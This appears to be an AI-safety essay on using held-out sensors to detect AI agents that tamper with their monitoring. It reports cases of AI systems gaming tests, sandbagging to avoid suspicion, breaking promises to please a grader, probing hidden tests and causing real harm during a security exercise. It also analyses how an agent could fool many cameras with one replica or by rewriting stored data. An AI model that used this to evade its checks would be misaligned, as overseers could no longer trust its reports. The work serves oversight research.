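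Such reasoning seems to be rare in ordinary use. The researchers confirmed it in about 1 in 10,000 conversations from a sample of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, and in about 3 in 10,000 responses from a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These figures include only cases where the model put the reasoning into words. An agent considering a theft would also have much more reason to think about hidden checks than most users give a model.

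### Misread surroundings

There is also evidence that the recognition figures overstate models' ability to do this, and much of their success may come from the way test questions look. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) used 5,733 prompts to separate a prompt's format from its context, so that models could not identify a test by its benchmark formatting. The best open model reached an AUROC of only 0.622. Two small models that had done moderately well on ordinary chat prompts, scoring 0.676 and 0.644, dropped to 0.508 and 0.491, no better than guessing.

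Going by format is reasonable, since a multiple-choice question about organic chemistry probably does come from an exam. But a vault has no such format, and this can matter a lot. Under the same instructions, the model that Donnelly and colleagues trained to print a section sign printed it on nearly every MMLU question but never on AgentHarm, a test in which the model uses software tools to carry out harmful requests. Guarding a diamond is more like AgentHarm than like an exam.

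Researchers also disagree about how much it matters whether a model recognizes a test. Donnelly and colleagues report that Knecht and colleagues (2026) inserted remarks about being tested into the reasoning of open models, or removed them, and found at most small effects on the answers. In *Value Leakage*, by contrast, telling models that a prompt was part of an evaluation made their answers much less biased. These results could both hold if models take a statement in the prompt as a hint about how to behave but give less weight to a stray sentence in their own reasoning.

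The most striking errors occurred outside the laboratory. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model's task was to retrieve secret information from a fictional company. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

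Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside machines installed it. The model described the internet as a simulation throughout, and when security scanners picked up its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

Anthropic then tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognized that it was dealing with real systems. It showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be real. During the incident itself, the model had clearly labeled about 1 percent as signs of the real internet, attributed 72 percent to the simulation, and not addressed the question for the rest. The model was able to interpret the evidence correctly,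 but its instructions and earlier conclusions seem to have kept it from doing so during the incident.

Other models made different mistakes. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was in a full replica. It later realized its mistake and stopped, although reruns from earlier points in the transcript suggest that this was partly luck. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was a legitimate target because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional one.

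In the first two cases, the model mistook a real situation for an artificial one. A detection rate does not count such false alarms, which is a reason not to read 45.5 percent or 43 percent as a measure of good judgment.

The errors also tended to be convenient for the models, since believing they were in a simulation allowed them to go on with their task. An agent planning to steal from a vault would find it convenient to believe that there is no second camera. If it had the same bias, it might see an unexplained cable, decide that the cable belonged to the heating system, and be caught by the cross-check.

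Overseers should not count on agents explaining away evidence of a hidden check. Anthropic's internal measurements gave weak signs that what Mythos 5 said did not always match its internal state, so the model may have had more doubts than it wrote down. It admitted possible real-world harm 27 percent of the time when the question came as a private note, compared with 13 percent otherwise. A plain statement that the host was on the public internet always stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Anthropic also found that biased reasoning has generally declined in its newer models, so a future agent may follow up on evidence, such as a cable, that today's agent explains away.

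### Software tests that agents never see

Evaluation awareness concerns what a model believes about a check. Hidden software tests measure something closer to the purpose of a held-out sensor, which is whether results that look good on the known check also hold up on an unknown one. Zhao and colleagues' SpecBench, with its 30 programming tasks, expresses this as a difference between two pass rates:

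gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

An agent that passes 98 percent of the visible tests and 60 percent of the hidden ones has a gap of 38 percentage points. The hidden tests require nothing beyond the written specification, which mentions that people will use the finished system in complex ways that combine its features. The agents therefore had a rough description of what to prepare for, though they never saw the hidden tests.

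The gap grew with the size of the task. Zhao and colleagues found that its 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The relationship was loose, with an R² of 0.21, so code length is a poor predictor of the gap on any one task.

Stronger models had smaller gaps, almost entirely because they did better on the hidden tests, but even the strongest had a gap. Zhao and colleagues ranked capability by MMLU score, which is a rough measure of programming ability.

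Letting the agents work longer did not reliably close the gap. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points under each of three search strategies. In several settings the gap widened as the search continued, probably because extra steps gave agents more chances to find solutions that passed only the visible tests. If the agents were trying to anticipate the hidden tests, they did so poorly.

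Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) used smaller problems in *EvilGenie* and made cheating easy. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming puzzles and a file of test cases that the agents could read and edit. They had first removed a random 30 percent of each puzzle's test cases, up to ten, and did not tell the agents that these existed. Nine puzzles had faulty or ambiguous tests, which left 145 clear ones.

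On the clear puzzles, three of Claude Code's solutions passed every visible and hidden test without solving the problem in general. They used heuristics, shortcuts that work for many inputs. For instance, a program might compute the answer properly for small inputs and always return zero for large ones. The percentages that Gabor and colleagues report imply that seven of Claude Code's improper solutions, including these three, passed the visible tests, and that the hidden tests caught the other four. Two honest solutions also passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, so four of the six mismatches were improper solutions.

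Nothing suggests that Claude Code had guessed what the hidden tests contained. The researchers had drawn them at random from the same collection as the visible tests, so both sets had the same blind spots. A shortcut that exploited a weakness in the visible tests would often work on the hidden ones too, just as a replica on the pedestal would fool two cameras of the same type. Hidden tests that combined features, as SpecBench's do, would probably have caught more. Gabor and colleagues found that a language model reading the finished code was a better detector than the hidden tests, but a vault's overseers have no equivalent of source code to show how a picture was produced.

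### Two explanations for a smaller gap

If the gap keeps shrinking as models improve, the two pass rates alone will not show whether the models have become more honest. Zhao and colleagues think that stronger models are better at working out what a specification requires, and a model that builds a proper database will pass hidden queries without considering whether they exist. But a model that expects hidden queries and prepares for them would also have a smaller gap.

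Recent results on cheating raise the same problem. The security company Gray Swan tested how often models exploit flaws in a grading system instead of doing the task. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate across 25 scenarios, at 0.8 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 was among the lowest at 4.1 percent, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8 percent. The developers of the two low-scoring models report that these models show more evaluation awareness than their predecessors, so some of their restraint could come from recognizing that they were being tested.

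In a LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested whether models behave differently when told that someone is measuring their behavior. A single line saying so was added to the start of a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The post describes its results as very tentative, and they come from one task. The added line may also have hinted that shortcuts were unwelcome. Even so, a settled dislike of cheating cannot fully explain why Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 without the line, because a model that was simply honest would have had little room to improve.

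Cheating rates can also fall because a test has become too easy, since a model that can solve a puzzle gains little by faking the answer. Gabor and colleagues saw less cheating from Anthropic's newer reasoning models on a fixed set of puzzles, but could not rule out that those models now cheat on harder tasks instead.

For software, it often makes no practical difference which of the two explanations is right. An agent that expects a hidden query to combine joining and grouping can prepare by writing a database that does both correctly. If it cannot guess the exact inputs, a table of memorized answers won't help, and working code may be the only way to pass. Anticipating the check then produces the result the developers wanted. This fails only when the hidden tests are predictable enough for an agent to handle each one as a special case.

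A hidden software test runs the program, so passing it means that at least that part of the program works. But a camera records only an image, which a replica could also supply, so an agent that correctly anticipates S2 could either keep the diamond safe or prepare a second false picture. Which is easier depends on what the agent can reach and how much effort faking would take.

In SpecBench and EvilGenie, the hidden tests ran on finished work, and the agents had no access to them while working. The AI in the vault operates the building while S2 is recording, so it may have a chance to interfere with the check itself. If it had a good idea of where S2 was and the means to cover it, agreement between S1 and S2 would be weaker evidence of honesty than a small gap between software tests.

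### Finding a physical sensor

None of these experiments measured whether a model can work out where a physical sensor is. Recognizing a test means judging the whole situation, and a hidden software test has no physical location. When o3 speculated about a hidden evaluation, it needed only the general idea that someone might compare two records.

The closest case of a model going from general suspicion to a particular target involved BrowseComp, a test of web research. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes runs in which the model recognized which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. That test is well known, and material about such tests tends to end up on the public web, but overseers need not publish anything about where they put a camera.

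It would not be hard to measure how well a model can infer where hidden cameras are. Researchers could give it a floor plan and a list of candidate sites, add or withhold clues such as an invoice or a glimpse of a ladder, and ask how likely each site was to hold a camera. Comparing its answers with the sites that real security staff had chosen would show how far the model could safely narrow the set of plausible sites. Mythos 5 recognized most of the evidence when asked about it but almost none while working on its task, so the researchers would also have to record whether a model running a building looks for cameras when nobody has mentioned them.

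## Whether the agent has any reason to fool sensors that do not score it

An agent could know exactly where a held-out camera is and still have no reason to fool it. Fooling a camera takes effort, which is wasted if nothing the agent wants depends on what that camera shows. John Wentworth builds a proposal on this idea in *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*. If the idea is sound, overseers need not worry much about how well an agent can infer where their sensors are.

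### The indifference argument

In Wentworth's setup, the predictor forecasts the readings of every sensor, including the held-out ones. The planner then picks a plan, A*, by this rule:

A* = argmax_A E[u(monitored readings after the plan) | do(A), monitored readings before it]

The function u turns readings into a score, for example by giving full marks to a picture of a diamond on a pedestal. E is the predicted average score, given the monitored sensors' readings so far. The notation "do(A)" means the vault carries out plan A, and "argmax" means the planner takes the plan with the highest expected score.

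The rule does not use held-out readings. One plan might send a false image only to S1, while another sends false images to both S1 and S2. The predictor forecasts different S2 readings for the two plans, but their scores are identical, so the planner is indifferent between them.

Even a small disadvantage will decide between two plans that otherwise score the same. Suppose the vault has one spare projector. Aiming it at S1 raises the expected score from 97 to 99 out of 100, while aiming it at S2 leaves the score at 97, so the planner will aim it at S1. Wentworth concludes that the planner won't fake the held-out readings if doing so involves any tradeoff with the planner's objectives.

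The argument covers only deliberate deception, so a fake diamond made to fool S1 might also fool S2 by accident. It is weakest when fooling S2 takes no extra work, because a planner indifferent to S2 has no reason to avoid fooling it. Overseers therefore do better with a held-out sensor that takes separate work to fool, such as a microphone when the score depends only on pictures.

### Agents that mind detection

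S2 can affect the score even though it does not appear in the rule. Suppose the overseers notice a mismatch and remove the replica from the vault while S1's readings still count. S1 then shows an empty pedestal, and the score drops. A good predictor would forecast this, and the planner would then prefer a plan that fools S2 as well. The planner stays indifferent to fooling S2 only if the overseers respond after the last reading that counts, which may be too late to stop a theft in progress. Wentworth's version avoids some of this problem by comparing the two forecasts before anyone carries out the plan.

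Training might also produce an agent that cares about more than the score. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* compares several motives that would lead to good results in training. An AI that wants only a high reward in the current episode (a set of actions that share one reward) may not care what happens to it afterward. Developers could test for this motive by honestly offering an AI full control of its training in an isolated environment. An AI with this motive would in theory set its reward to the maximum, even if it understood that the developers might then refuse to deploy it. In the vault, it would fake S1, ignore S2 and fail the cross-check.

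An "influence-seeker", by contrast, wants developers to keep using it and will give up reward to ensure that. A schemer behaves the same way to serve some further goal. Both would have a reason to fool S2, since a mismatch could lead the overseers to replace them. Even an AI that cares only about the current episode might have this reason if it regards its whole deployment in the vault as one episode, because that episode would include next month's inspection.

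Even a weak preference for staying undiscovered could give the agent a reason to fake S2. Suppose that faking S2 lowers its expected score by 1 point out of 100, and that leaving S2 alone carries a 50 percent chance of discovery. The agent will fake S2 if it values staying undiscovered at more than 2 points. Redwood Research similarly argues that a small amount of long-term ambition could lead an AI to quietly undermine its developers when doing so would reduce its reward only slightly. Wentworth's argument depends on a near-tie between plans, so a slight preference is enough to decide which one the agent chooses.

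At least one model has given up part of its score to avoid suspicion. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The model had obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is a single episode, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that an agent will never give up any of its score to satisfy a check that may not exist.

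### A thief with reasons of their own

Wentworth thinks held-out sensors are probably enough to detect tampering by the planner, but a thief may also want to fool the overseers and could try to put a screen in front of every camera. The planner could help the thief without caring about S2. If it leaves a door unlocked for a thief who will fake all the readings, the forecast for S1 is as good as if the diamond were safe, and the forecast for S2 matches.

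A thief who doesn't know the diamond in detail may copy it imperfectly. In the hardest case that Wentworth tries to solve, the thief has the real diamond to work from, and the forecast readings are the same whether or not there is a theft. The predictor may then never determine whether the diamond is gone, because it can forecast the readings without that information. A commenter points out that the readings become identical only after the tampering. The predictor must have inferred from earlier readings that a thief was coming, but people don't know which signs to look for.

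Wentworth sets aside thieves who can run the AI's own software. Such a thief could look up what the predictor expects and then do something else.

### Maxwell's dull recording

Wentworth's rule contains the score that the developers intended, but the AI may instead have learned to satisfy a person who sees every sensor, which would give it a reason to fool S2. Maxwell's repair, a scoring function whose S2 input never changes, is meant to remove that reason. If F2(A, S1, S2) is the function that locates the diamond, the version for planning is

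F1_only(A, S1) = F2(A, S1, dull S2 recording)

Having learned from staged scenes to trust S2 over its other inputs, F2 should give no extra points for corrupting the real one.

One weakness of the repair is that it removes information from the score. If S2 covers the pedestal, a dull recording shows the diamond sitting there. A function that relies on S2 for the pedestal will report that the diamond is safe whatever the planner does, so the planner has no reason to protect it. If S2 covers a ventilation duct instead, the score can still depend on what S1 shows of the pedestal, but S2 is a poorer cross-check because it reveals less about the diamond.

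F2 may also stop relying on S2. The staged scenes can cover only some of the ways the other inputs might conflict with a dull recording, and a planner searching for high scores is likely to try combinations that nobody staged. In some of these, F2 might infer from the actions that something was wrong with S2 and lower the score. The planner would then have a reason to disguise the tampering.

The repair also uses S2's readings in training, so S2 is no longer strictly held out, and the AI may learn about it from the data. Maxwell changes only the score, so an agent that wants to avoid replacement would still have a reason to fool S2.

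### What training on behavior can guarantee

Developers want to be certain that an AI has learned the score they wrote. Friedl and colleagues, who introduced the evaluation simulator, prove that feedback on an AI's behavior cannot make developers similarly certain that the AI is honest.

An honest agent and an evaluation simulator can behave identically throughout training. In one example, an AI learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the AI may have learned to predict the engineer's verdict. The difference will appear only when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

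A cross-check compares two physical records, so a dishonest AI that has fooled only one camera will still produce a mismatch. The theorem doesn't settle whether a cross-check detects tampering, because it concerns the honesty of the AI's answers, which a cross-check doesn't use.

How well the cross-check works depends on which grader the AI simulates. A perfect simulator of a grader who sees only S1 behaves much like Wentworth's planner, dishonest but indifferent to S2. A simulator of a grader who sees every sensor has a reason to fool them all. Learnable mistakes by the grader guarantee that a fully capable agent will be a simulator, but in the vault they could also make the cross-check more likely to catch its dishonesty. Suppose a false image on S1 sometimes deceives the grader in training, while S2 shows the truth. An AI that tried to satisfy a viewer of both cameras would lose points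 in those cases, so training would favor an AI that cared only about S1. Few developers would want to train a guard this way, since it means rewarding theft.

If the grader makes no mistakes in training, the simulator is only a possible outcome. Real training methods may also favor some goals over others, for instance because they are simpler. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables. None of this establishes how often an AI in training would come to care about S2, so that has to be tested experimentally.

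### Models with opposite beliefs about their grader

The most relevant experiment so far was published in July 2026 by Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI. They tested whether models do what they believe their grader rewards, even when they believe their developers or users want something else. Ordinary tests cannot show this, because trying to satisfy the grader and trying to satisfy the developers lead to the same behavior whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

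Højmark and colleagues therefore gave models false beliefs that separated the two. They did this by training the models further on invented memos, news articles and academic papers, about 4,600 documents for each party to the conflict. They avoided stating the beliefs in a prompt because a model might disbelieve them or recognize a test. They taught one copy of a model that the grader rewards some feature, f, and that another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. They taught a second copy the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted and never showed an AI acting on it, so the models had no example to imitate.

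The basic measure is the difference between the two copies in how often they produce the feature:

gap = rate of f (grader wants f, authority does not) − rate of f (authority wants f, grader does not)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers needed an opposing authority because models often assumed that everyone wanted the same thing. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership must endorse the law.

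The researchers first used unimportant choices, such as single or double quotation marks in a program. They tested four checkpoints (saved versions) from o3's capability training. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

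The researchers then turned to honesty. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, but cannot finish its programming task without it. The two copies of each checkpoint broke the promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished |
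|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise and made the late checkpoint's odds nearly 70 times as high. In a transcript the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then considered that the automatic tests would fail unless it finished the task, so it made the promise and broke it. A second test that pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports showed the same pattern.

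Højmark and colleagues also measured two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favor was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original. The smaller change in Kimi K2.5 fits Redwood Research's separate impression that its training had affected that model less.

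To check the method further, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the leadership or users. The measurements generally identified the authority each version was trained to please, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because the original model already favored the grader.

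An agent like the late checkpoint would probably ignore S2 if it believed that S2 did not count toward its score, even if it knew that the overseers wanted both cameras left alone. This is some support for Wentworth. But the models were acting on false beliefs, so leaving S2 out of the score may not be enough unless the agent also believes that the overseers have left it out. If it had read that overseers punish mismatches, it might fool S2 even though no mismatch had ever lowered its score.

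Some models try to find hidden checks that affect their score. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. A vault agent that believed S2 affected its score might similarly try to find it.

The experiment did not include a sensor or any other check that the models could tamper with, and its evidence about training over time comes from a single run. It also did not distinguish a model that wants its grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants approval to avoid modification. This distinction matters for the vault because the second kind of model has more reason to hide a mismatch that does not affect its reward. In the discussion of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, the researchers' forum post about the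 study, one of them expects that more capable models may see through the invented documents, which could stop the method from working.

### How repeated use supplies the missing reason

Even if an agent starts out with no reason to fool S2, a team that keeps changing the design until the mismatch disappears may end up with an agent that fools both cameras. S2 never lowers any agent's score, but it affects the team's decisions, and so it influences the design much as a monitored sensor would.

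For this reason, Wentworth accepted a commenter's description of the check as "one-time-use". The commenter who found this description too strict distinguished three types of system. Type A fakes only the monitored sensors, type B fakes all of them, and type C is honest. A mismatch exposes type A, and a pass rules it out but doesn't show whether the system is type B or type C.

Suppose a new system has a 50 percent chance of being type A, 10 percent of being B and 40 percent of being C. Only B and C would pass, and only C is honest, so a pass raises the probability of honesty from 40 to 80 percent. But each failure is evidence that the team's training tends to produce systems that fake sensors, which makes type B more likely relative to type C. If repeated failures make B and C equally likely, a system that passes has only a 50 percent chance of being honest.

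How fast this happens depends on what the attempts have in common. Imagine that the team is using one of two training methods and thinks each equally likely. The better method produces type A 40 percent of the time and type C 60 percent. The worse one produces type A 60 percent of the time, and B and C 20 percent each. Together they give the same starting probabilities as before. Each failure then multiplies the odds that the team has the worse method by 1.5, and a later pass becomes less reassuring:

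| Failures before the first pass | Probability that the passing system is honest |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 51% |

With these numbers, the commenter is right that the check loses its value gradually. If the attempts were independent, earlier failures would not matter and a pass would always mean 80 percent, but that seems too optimistic. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post about a similar problem, treats each idea for aligning AI as having an independent chance of working. A commenter there expects a lot of correlation, with a decent chance that many of the ideas work and a decent chance that almost none do.

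The table also assumes that the team throws away each failed system and starts again. In the post's example of why this matters, 10 percent of AIs are aligned, meaning they have the goals their developers intended. Of the aligned AIs, 90 percent pass a test, and 90 percent of the others fail it. If developers discard each failure and try a different idea, an AI that eventually passes has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. If they instead train the AI to pass, and a tiny change is enough to hide its misalignment, the chance probably stays at about 10 percent.

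In the vault, the equivalent would be a team that adjusts each type A system until the mismatch goes away, which turns it into type B. Every system would then pass, so a pass would leave the probability of honesty at its initial 40 percent. Real development usually falls in between. A team that studies S2's footage to find out exactly why the pictures differed is close to training against S2, even if it builds the next system from scratch.

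The commenter who wanted a single use hopes the check never finds anything, because the team should have a strong argument that the system is safe before running it. If the system fails the check, the team should rethink its approach and add more safeguards of different kinds. The other commenter suggests holding more sensors in reserve and reading them only after a system has passed the earlier ones. This could help a lot. Suppose that after a pass on S2, the system is equally likely to be type B, which can fool S2, or type C, which is honest. If only a quarter of type B systems can also fool the reserve sensor, passing that second check raises the probability of honesty from 50 percent back up to 80 percent.

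Competition may make it hard for developers to keep sensors out of the score. Redwood Research argues that if training keeps producing AIs that fail, developers will have to deploy a visibly misaligned system, train harder against the warning signs, or fall behind their rivals. Some may decide that a sensor is more useful in the score than in reserve. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a response to the post on misalignment detectors, argues that some measures are better used in training, though what developers leave out of training determines how well they can measure alignment. Adding S2 to the score would rule out fakes that fool only S1, but the overseers would lose S2 as an independent check.

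### How many looks a hidden dataset can bear

Statisticians face a similar problem when they test their conclusions on a holdout set, which is data kept apart from the rest. If they choose each new hypothesis after seeing how the last one did on the holdout, they may fit its accidental features. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes an algorithm called Thresholdout that lets analysts use the same holdout many times. An analyst submits a function, and the algorithm compares its average value on the training data with its average on the holdout. If the two averages are close, the analyst learns only that. Otherwise, the analyst receives the holdout average with random noise added.

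For a holdout of n data points, the number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with n, provided that the number of times the analyst overfits grows no faster than n². Answers that find no overfitting therefore use up very little of the holdout's value compared with answers that find it. Methods that must answer every question with a number face a stricter limit. According to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), an efficient method needs data that grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so ten times as much data would allow about a hundred times as many questions.

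Dwork and colleagues give a simpler argument for why failures do so much damage. Suppose an analysis has at most a one-in-a-million chance of misleading the analyst on fresh data. There are up to 2^k possible sequences of k pass-or-fail answers, and each could have led the analyst to a different next step. The chance of a misleading result is therefore at most 2^k in a million. This limit is about 0.1 percent after 10 answers, but after 20 it exceeds 100 percent and guarantees nothing.

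If the analyst stops at the first failure, far fewer records are possible. A series of up to 100 checks can fail at any check or not at all, so there are 101 possible records and the limit is about 0.01 percent. This supports the stricter commenter's instinct to treat a failure as serious, and suggests that repeated passes do much less damage. It also suggests telling the developers only whether S2 agreed with S1 and withholding the footage, which reveals far more than a yes or no.

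The comparison with the vault fails once the AI can influence S2. Dwork and colleagues assume that the dataset stays fixed and that analysts can reach the holdout only through the algorithm. S2 produces new readings in every trial, and an agent that has found the camera may be able to change them. Thresholdout protects against patterns that arise by chance in a limited sample, which a larger sample would expose. A type B system's fake does not depend on chance, so if the agent has covered S2 properly, more footage will show the same diamond.

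## What it takes to tamper with every plausible sensor

An agent that suspects hidden sensors and has a reason to fool them must still tamper well enough that all the readings agree. It can prepare a separate false picture for each place a camera might be, or it can use a single fake, such as a counterfeit diamond, that deceives many sensors at once. Extra sensors make the first approach much harder, but they may not help against a single fake.

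### Faking the sensors one at a time

An agent that works site by site has to cover its whole plausible set, so its effort grows with the number of places where a sensor might be. Its chance of success depends on how many sensors are really there. If each fake works with probability p, and the fakes succeed or fail independently, then

chance of fooling all n sensors = p^n

| Success rate per sensor | 5 sensors | 50 sensors | 500 sensors |
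|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |
| 0.9999 | 99.95% | 99.5% | 95% |

An agent whose fakes each fail one time in a hundred will probably succeed against all of five sensors, but has only a 0.7 percent chance of succeeding against all of 500. If it improves until its fakes fail one time in ten thousand, its chance against 500 sensors rises to 95 percent. The overseers would then need 50,000 sensors to bring that chance back down to 0.7 percent.

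Sites and sensors affect the agent differently, because an empty site cannot produce a mismatch. If 500 candidate sites hold only five sensors, the agent has to prepare 500 fakes, but only five of them have to work. With a success rate of 0.99, its chance is then 95 percent and not 0.7 percent. Empty sites cost the agent effort, while real sensors also add to its risk. (A botched fake at an empty site might still give the agent away if a real camera elsewhere has it in view.)

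The formula also assumes that the agent's attempts to fool each sensor succeed or fail independently, which is often wrong. Suppose all the cameras are the same model, and the agent has one trick for feeding them false images. The trick is equally likely to work always or 98 percent of the time. The average success rate is still 99 percent, but the chance of fooling all 500 cameras is now about 50 percent, because there is a 50 percent chance that the trick never fails. If all the fakes succeed or fail together, the chance is 99 percent however many cameras there are. Overseers who want the protection shown in the table therefore need sensors that fail for unrelated reasons, which probably means different manufacturers, power supplies and cables.

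The fake images must also be consistent with one another. Fifty cameras make 1,225 pairs, and a shadow that falls the wrong way in one image could expose the agent. If the agent can build a detailed three-dimensional model of the vault, it can draw every camera's view from that model, and the views will match. Timing may be harder, because unless the agent can cover all the cameras at once, the ones it has not reached yet will film it working on the others.

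### One fake for many sensors

Commenters on Wentworth's proposal pointed out that a screen meant only for S1 may also fool a hidden camera beside it. This is more likely the farther the screen is from the cameras.

The closer a fake is to the pedestal, the less out of place it looks from a second camera. Suppose S1 and S2 are 10 centimeters apart and 5 meters from the pedestal, and each takes a picture 1,920 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees. If a flat screen 1 meter in front of the pedestal shows an image that looks right from S1, the diamond will be about 9 pixels out of place in S2's picture. If the screen is only 10 centimeters in front of the pedestal, the error is less than a pixel, which overseers could easily mistake for a slight misalignment of the cameras. A replica on the pedestal is in the right place from every angle, so it can fool every camera in the room, including ones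 the agent has never thought about.

As one commenter warned, a dense grid of monitored cameras can push the agent toward such a replica. Spending more on monitored cameras can therefore make the hidden ones less useful.

ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives a mathematical example of the same behavior. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by picking a smaller number a at random and dividing aⁿ by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. Every prime passes, and most other numbers fail. A second try with a different a exposes most of those that passed by luck. But a few numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a even though they are not prime. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. Testing 561 with hundreds of values of a would bring someone no closer to the truth than testing it with one, much as an owner would learn nothing more by adding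 hundreds of cameras if they all pointed at a replica.

The Rabin–Miller test, a different kind of test, quickly shows that 561 is not prime. When n is prime, only 1 and −1 leave a remainder of 1 when you square them and divide by n. Dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves 67, and 67² is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1. So 67 is an extra square root of 1, which a prime would not allow. ARC uses the example to ask whether an AI's predictor might forecast good-looking readings without containing anything that distinguishes real success from tampering.

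### Sensors of a different kind

One remedy, also from the comment thread, is to hold back a whole kind of data that takes separate work to fake. In the vault, this could be data from a scale under the pedestal or a probe that measures how well the gem conducts heat. A glass replica that looks perfect on camera would fail the heat test, because diamond conducts heat far better than glass.

This helps most against an agent that is indifferent to the held-out sensors, since it has no reason to match a diamond's weight or heat conduction. An agent that wants to fool them all has to guess which properties the overseers might measure and find an object that matches on all of them. Some substitutes match on several, such as moissanite, a synthetic gem that looks like diamond and conducts heat well enough to pass many jewelers' testers. Each further property rules out more substitutes, until the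 easiest way to pass is to use another diamond.

Some of the diamond programs that Roger and colleagues wrote alter the measurements separately, and others replace the whole vault with a fake one that has similar properties. The three measurements (shine, hardness and a printed description) differ in kind, so most of the decoy objects match on only one of them.

Zapzalka et al. (2025), in *Disentangling Misreporting from Genuine Adaptation in Strategic Settings*, offer a more general reason to look at different kinds of evidence. A real change has later effects that a false report of it does not. If a clinic falsely records that a patient has diabetes, for example, the patient will not start to need diabetic care. They compare how strongly a recorded feature affects later variables in data that may have been manipulated and in unmanipulated data. They prove that this comparison can reveal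 the rate of misreporting, and test it on data from Medicare, the US public health insurance program.

The method estimates a rate over many cases, so it could not show whether one particular diamond is missing. But it suggests using held-out sensors to measure the consequences of an outcome. Roger and colleagues mention an AI that runs a power plant and hacks the electricity meters instead of generating power. A hidden thermometer in the cooling water would expose it, unless the AI also heated the water.

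Using a variety of sensors does not help if all their readings end up in the same place. An agent that controls the computer where the overseers store their data can rewrite the camera footage, weights and temperatures together. ARC worries about an extreme case in which a "sensor reading" is whatever ends up in a dataset in some datacenter, so a successful AI rebellion could erase all evidence of itself. Overseers can make this harder by storing the held-out readings separately or by attaching cryptographic tags that the agent cannot forge.

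ARC also considers making sensors so robust that no one could fool them without trying to. Random actions almost never produce a convincing false picture, so any system that proposed a plan to produce one would have to be aiming at it, and overseers might be able to detect that aim. This would deal with accidental deception, but ARC finds both making the sensors robust and detecting the aim challenging. One difficulty is that there is always a simple action that leads to tampering, which is to build another agent to do it. ARC hopes other safeguards can handle that case.

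### When honest work is cheaper

Whether extra sensors make an agent behave depends on its other options. Suppose, for illustration, that covering a candidate site takes the agent 1 unit of effort, a single fake takes 60, and actually protecting the diamond takes 100. With 20 sites, the agent covers them all, using 20 units. With more than 60 sites, the single fake takes less effort than covering them all, and the agent will use it no matter how many more sites are added.

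Honest work never wins here, because the single fake costs less at any number of sites. Now suppose that the overseers add a scale and a heat probe, and that matching the diamond's weight and heat conduction raises the price of the fake to 120:

| Candidate sites | Cheapest option if a single fake costs 60 | Cheapest option if a single fake costs 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Cover every site (20) | Cover every site (20) |
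| 80 | Single fake (60) | Cover every site (80) |
| 150 | Single fake (60) | Honest work (100) |
| 500 | Single fake (60) | Honest work (100) |

More sensors favor honesty only when every way of faking takes more effort than doing the task. In the right-hand column, the overseers need the fake to be hard to produce and also need more than 100 sites. If they had only one of these, the agent could still cheat with less effort than the task takes.

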